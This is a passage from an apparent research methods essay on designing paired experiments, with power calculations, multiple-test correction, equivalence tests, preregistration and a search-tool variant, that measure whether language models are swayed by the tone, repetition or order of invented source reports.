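Suppose we record whether the model names B, and compare one assertive prompt with the matching hedged prompt in each world. The two answers will probably agree in most worlds. Only the pairs that disagree, called discordant pairs, show whether tone has an effect. If it has none, the discordant pairs should split about evenly between those where the model names B only under the assertive prompt and those where it names B only under the hedged one. McNemar's test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the actual one would be in that case.

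Metales and colleagues used this test to compare one report with three copies. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22 answers changed to "true" with the copies and 12 changed the other way, a net rise of 12.5 percentage points. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time. With only 80 claims and so many answers changing in both directions, the experiment was unlikely to detect a rise of that size.

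The experimenter can work out in advance how many worlds are necessary. Let e be the smallest difference worth detecting and d the share of pairs that are discordant. Then:

worlds = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − e²))² / e²

The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no effect. The figure 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it will detect a real difference of size e 80% of the time. Suppose that assertive wording wins B the answer in 15% of worlds and loses it in 5%. The difference is then 10 points, and 20% of the pairs are discordant:

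(1.96 × √0.20 + 0.84 × √0.19)² / 0.01 ≈ 155

So the experiment needs about 155 worlds by this approximate formula. The exact version of the test, which Metales and colleagues used, would need roughly 10% to 15% more.

This number is sensitive to both assumptions. If 30% of the pairs are discordant, the experiment needs about 233 worlds. If it must instead detect a difference of 5 points rather than 10, it needs about 626. A small pilot with separate worlds can give a reasonable estimate of the discordant share. Pairing saves a lot of work. With different worlds for the two wordings, detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 388 worlds in each group.

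The calculation covers one pair of prompts per world. The full design has six assertive prompts and six hedged ones, and averaging over them should give a more precise estimate. But answers about the same town and archive tend to resemble one another, so 155 worlds with 12 prompts each do not provide 1,860 separate pieces of evidence. The usual remedy is to draw whole worlds at random, with all their prompts, and recalculate the effect, repeating this many times to see how much the effect varies. Huang, Liu and colleagues and Shao and colleagues both did this. The result still covers only the wordings that the experimenter wrote, unless the analysis also allows for differences between them.

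### Several tests, and evidence of no effect

The design tests four effects. If none of them existed and the tests were independent, running each at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. Holm's method corrects for this by ranking the four results from strongest to weakest. The strongest must pass at 1.25% (a quarter of 5%), the next at about 1.67%, the third at 2.5% and the last at 5%, and testing stops at the first failure. To keep 80% power for a 10-point difference at the strictest level, the experiment needs about 220 worlds instead of 155. Testing ten models would require 40 tests, so the experimenter must decide beforehand whether to draw conclusions about each model or about their average.

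For confirmation, the experimenter has to compare the difference in the model's stated probabilities with the correct difference of 27.5 points. Testing only whether the effect is above zero isn't enough, because the invented model would pass easily with an effect of 18 points.

The other three effects should be zero, and failing to find an effect doesn't show that there isn't one. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any effect larger than a limit the experimenter chose beforehand. Fitch set a limit of 0.15 nats for the order effect, and none of the ten prompt styles passed. Showing that a cue has almost no effect can take far more data than detecting a large effect. With 20% of pairs discordant, an experiment would need nearly 700 worlds for an 80% chance of ruling out effects beyond 5 points in either direction, even if the true effect were zero. An experiment that measured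 stated probabilities would usually need fewer worlds, provided the probabilities vary less than yes-or-no choices.

All these decisions leave room for an experimenter to try several analyses and report the most striking one, possibly without meaning to. Preregistration limits this by having the experimenter file a dated plan before collecting the results. The plan lists the four effects, the prompts, the number of worlds, the model versions, the tests, and the rules for refusals and unfinished answers. Shao and colleagues registered two main tests on OSF, a public registry for research plans, before making their formal requests. For one test they also registered how precise the estimate had to be, so when they found no difference, they could report something more useful than "not significant". Plans usually change, and readers can judge the changes better if they are disclosed. Shao and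 colleagues later listed eight departures from the registered rules and six corrections to their code.

The experiment is unlikely to be too expensive. Shao and colleagues paid $99.45 for about 57,600 responses from four commercial models. The 12 conditions, the eight extra ones and the three baselines make 23 prompts per world, or 46 with the names exchanged. With 220 worlds, that is 10,120 prompts per model, not counting the questions about whether the model noticed the cues.

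### The same documents behind a search tool

The experimenter can next put the same reports behind a search tool, following Xiao and Yu. Each report becomes a web page of a few hundred words, with a note in the text giving its origin. The first results page lists all four pages, with either A's or B's first, and the agent's instructions state that the order is random. The titles and snippets leave out the towns' names, so the agent has to open a page to find out which town it supports. A title can still sound confident or tentative, as in "Where the Marrowlin archive is" and "Where the Marrowlin archive may be". The experimenter can then test whether the agent opens pages with confident titles more often, which is impossible with a fixed prompt.

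The program records each query, the pages it returned, the pages the agent opened, their order, and the final answer. Xiao and Yu counted an agent as adopting the wrong name if a grader marked its answer incorrect and the answer contained that name, so an incorrect answer that only mentioned the name could count as choosing it. To avoid this, the agent should end its answer with a line in a fixed format that gives either one town or a refusal, along with a probability.

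There are now two correct probabilities to compare with the answer. One uses all the pages, and the other uses only those the agent opened. The total error is the sum of two parts:

answer − P(B, all pages) = [answer − P(B, opened pages)] + [P(B, opened pages) − P(B, all pages)]

Suppose three independent reports support B and one page supports A. The agent reads A's page and one of B's reports, then gives B a probability of 40%. The correct probability is 50% given the two pages it read and 77.5% given all four. The agent's estimate is 10 points too low because it weighed the pages badly, and another 27.5 points too low because it didn't read the other two. A better instruction for weighing sources could correct at most the 10-point error.

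One version should allow enough tool calls to open every page, and another only enough to open two. In the first, the agent chooses to leave any unread page unopened. In the second, it can't read every page, so the experiment tests which ones it prioritizes. Opening a copy gives the agent as much evidence as opening the original, provided the copy identifies its source.

Xiao and Yu compared searching agents with models that received all the documents, so the two groups had different evidence. A closer comparison would give the pages an agent opened, in the same order, to a fresh copy of the model without search tools. If the fresh copy gives the same answer, the ranking affected the agent by changing what it read. If the answers differ, something else about searching matters, perhaps the agent's earlier queries or the number of steps it had taken.

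### What the design cannot show about real sources

Real web pages don't state that their author is right 65% of the time. Doing well on the Marrowlin prompts shows that a model can apply stated rules, which may have become easy for the strongest models. When the prompt included all the figures, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave probabilities within 0.1 percentage points of the exact posterior in nearly all of the 2,976 worlds that Shao and colleagues used. In a later run with 998 of those worlds, the prompt described the dependence between reports in words instead of numbers. Claude Opus 5.5 then came that close in only 319 worlds, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435. This shows that success with full information is weak evidence about what a model will do with less, though it doesn't measure bad judgment, since nobody could have reliably reached the exact figure without the numbers.

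The design also can't show whether a habit is harmful on the web, because the coin-toss rule makes tone unrelated to accuracy in the experiment. If confident pages on some subject are more accurate, a model with a tone effect of 14 points might do better there than a model with none, although it would look worse in this experiment. To find out, researchers would need to measure how often confident, repeated or highly ranked claims are true, using a large set of real claims with known answers. That relationship probably differs between medical journals and shopping sites, and it could change once people learn which cues the models follow.

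Using invented facts keeps prior knowledge from affecting the measurements, but most real questions involve some prior knowledge. The reports are one sentence long, or a few hundred words when retrieved through the search tool, and contain no arguments. In Ni's experiment, adding an argument reversed the effect of placement, so the order effect for bare statements may not hold for pages that argue a case.
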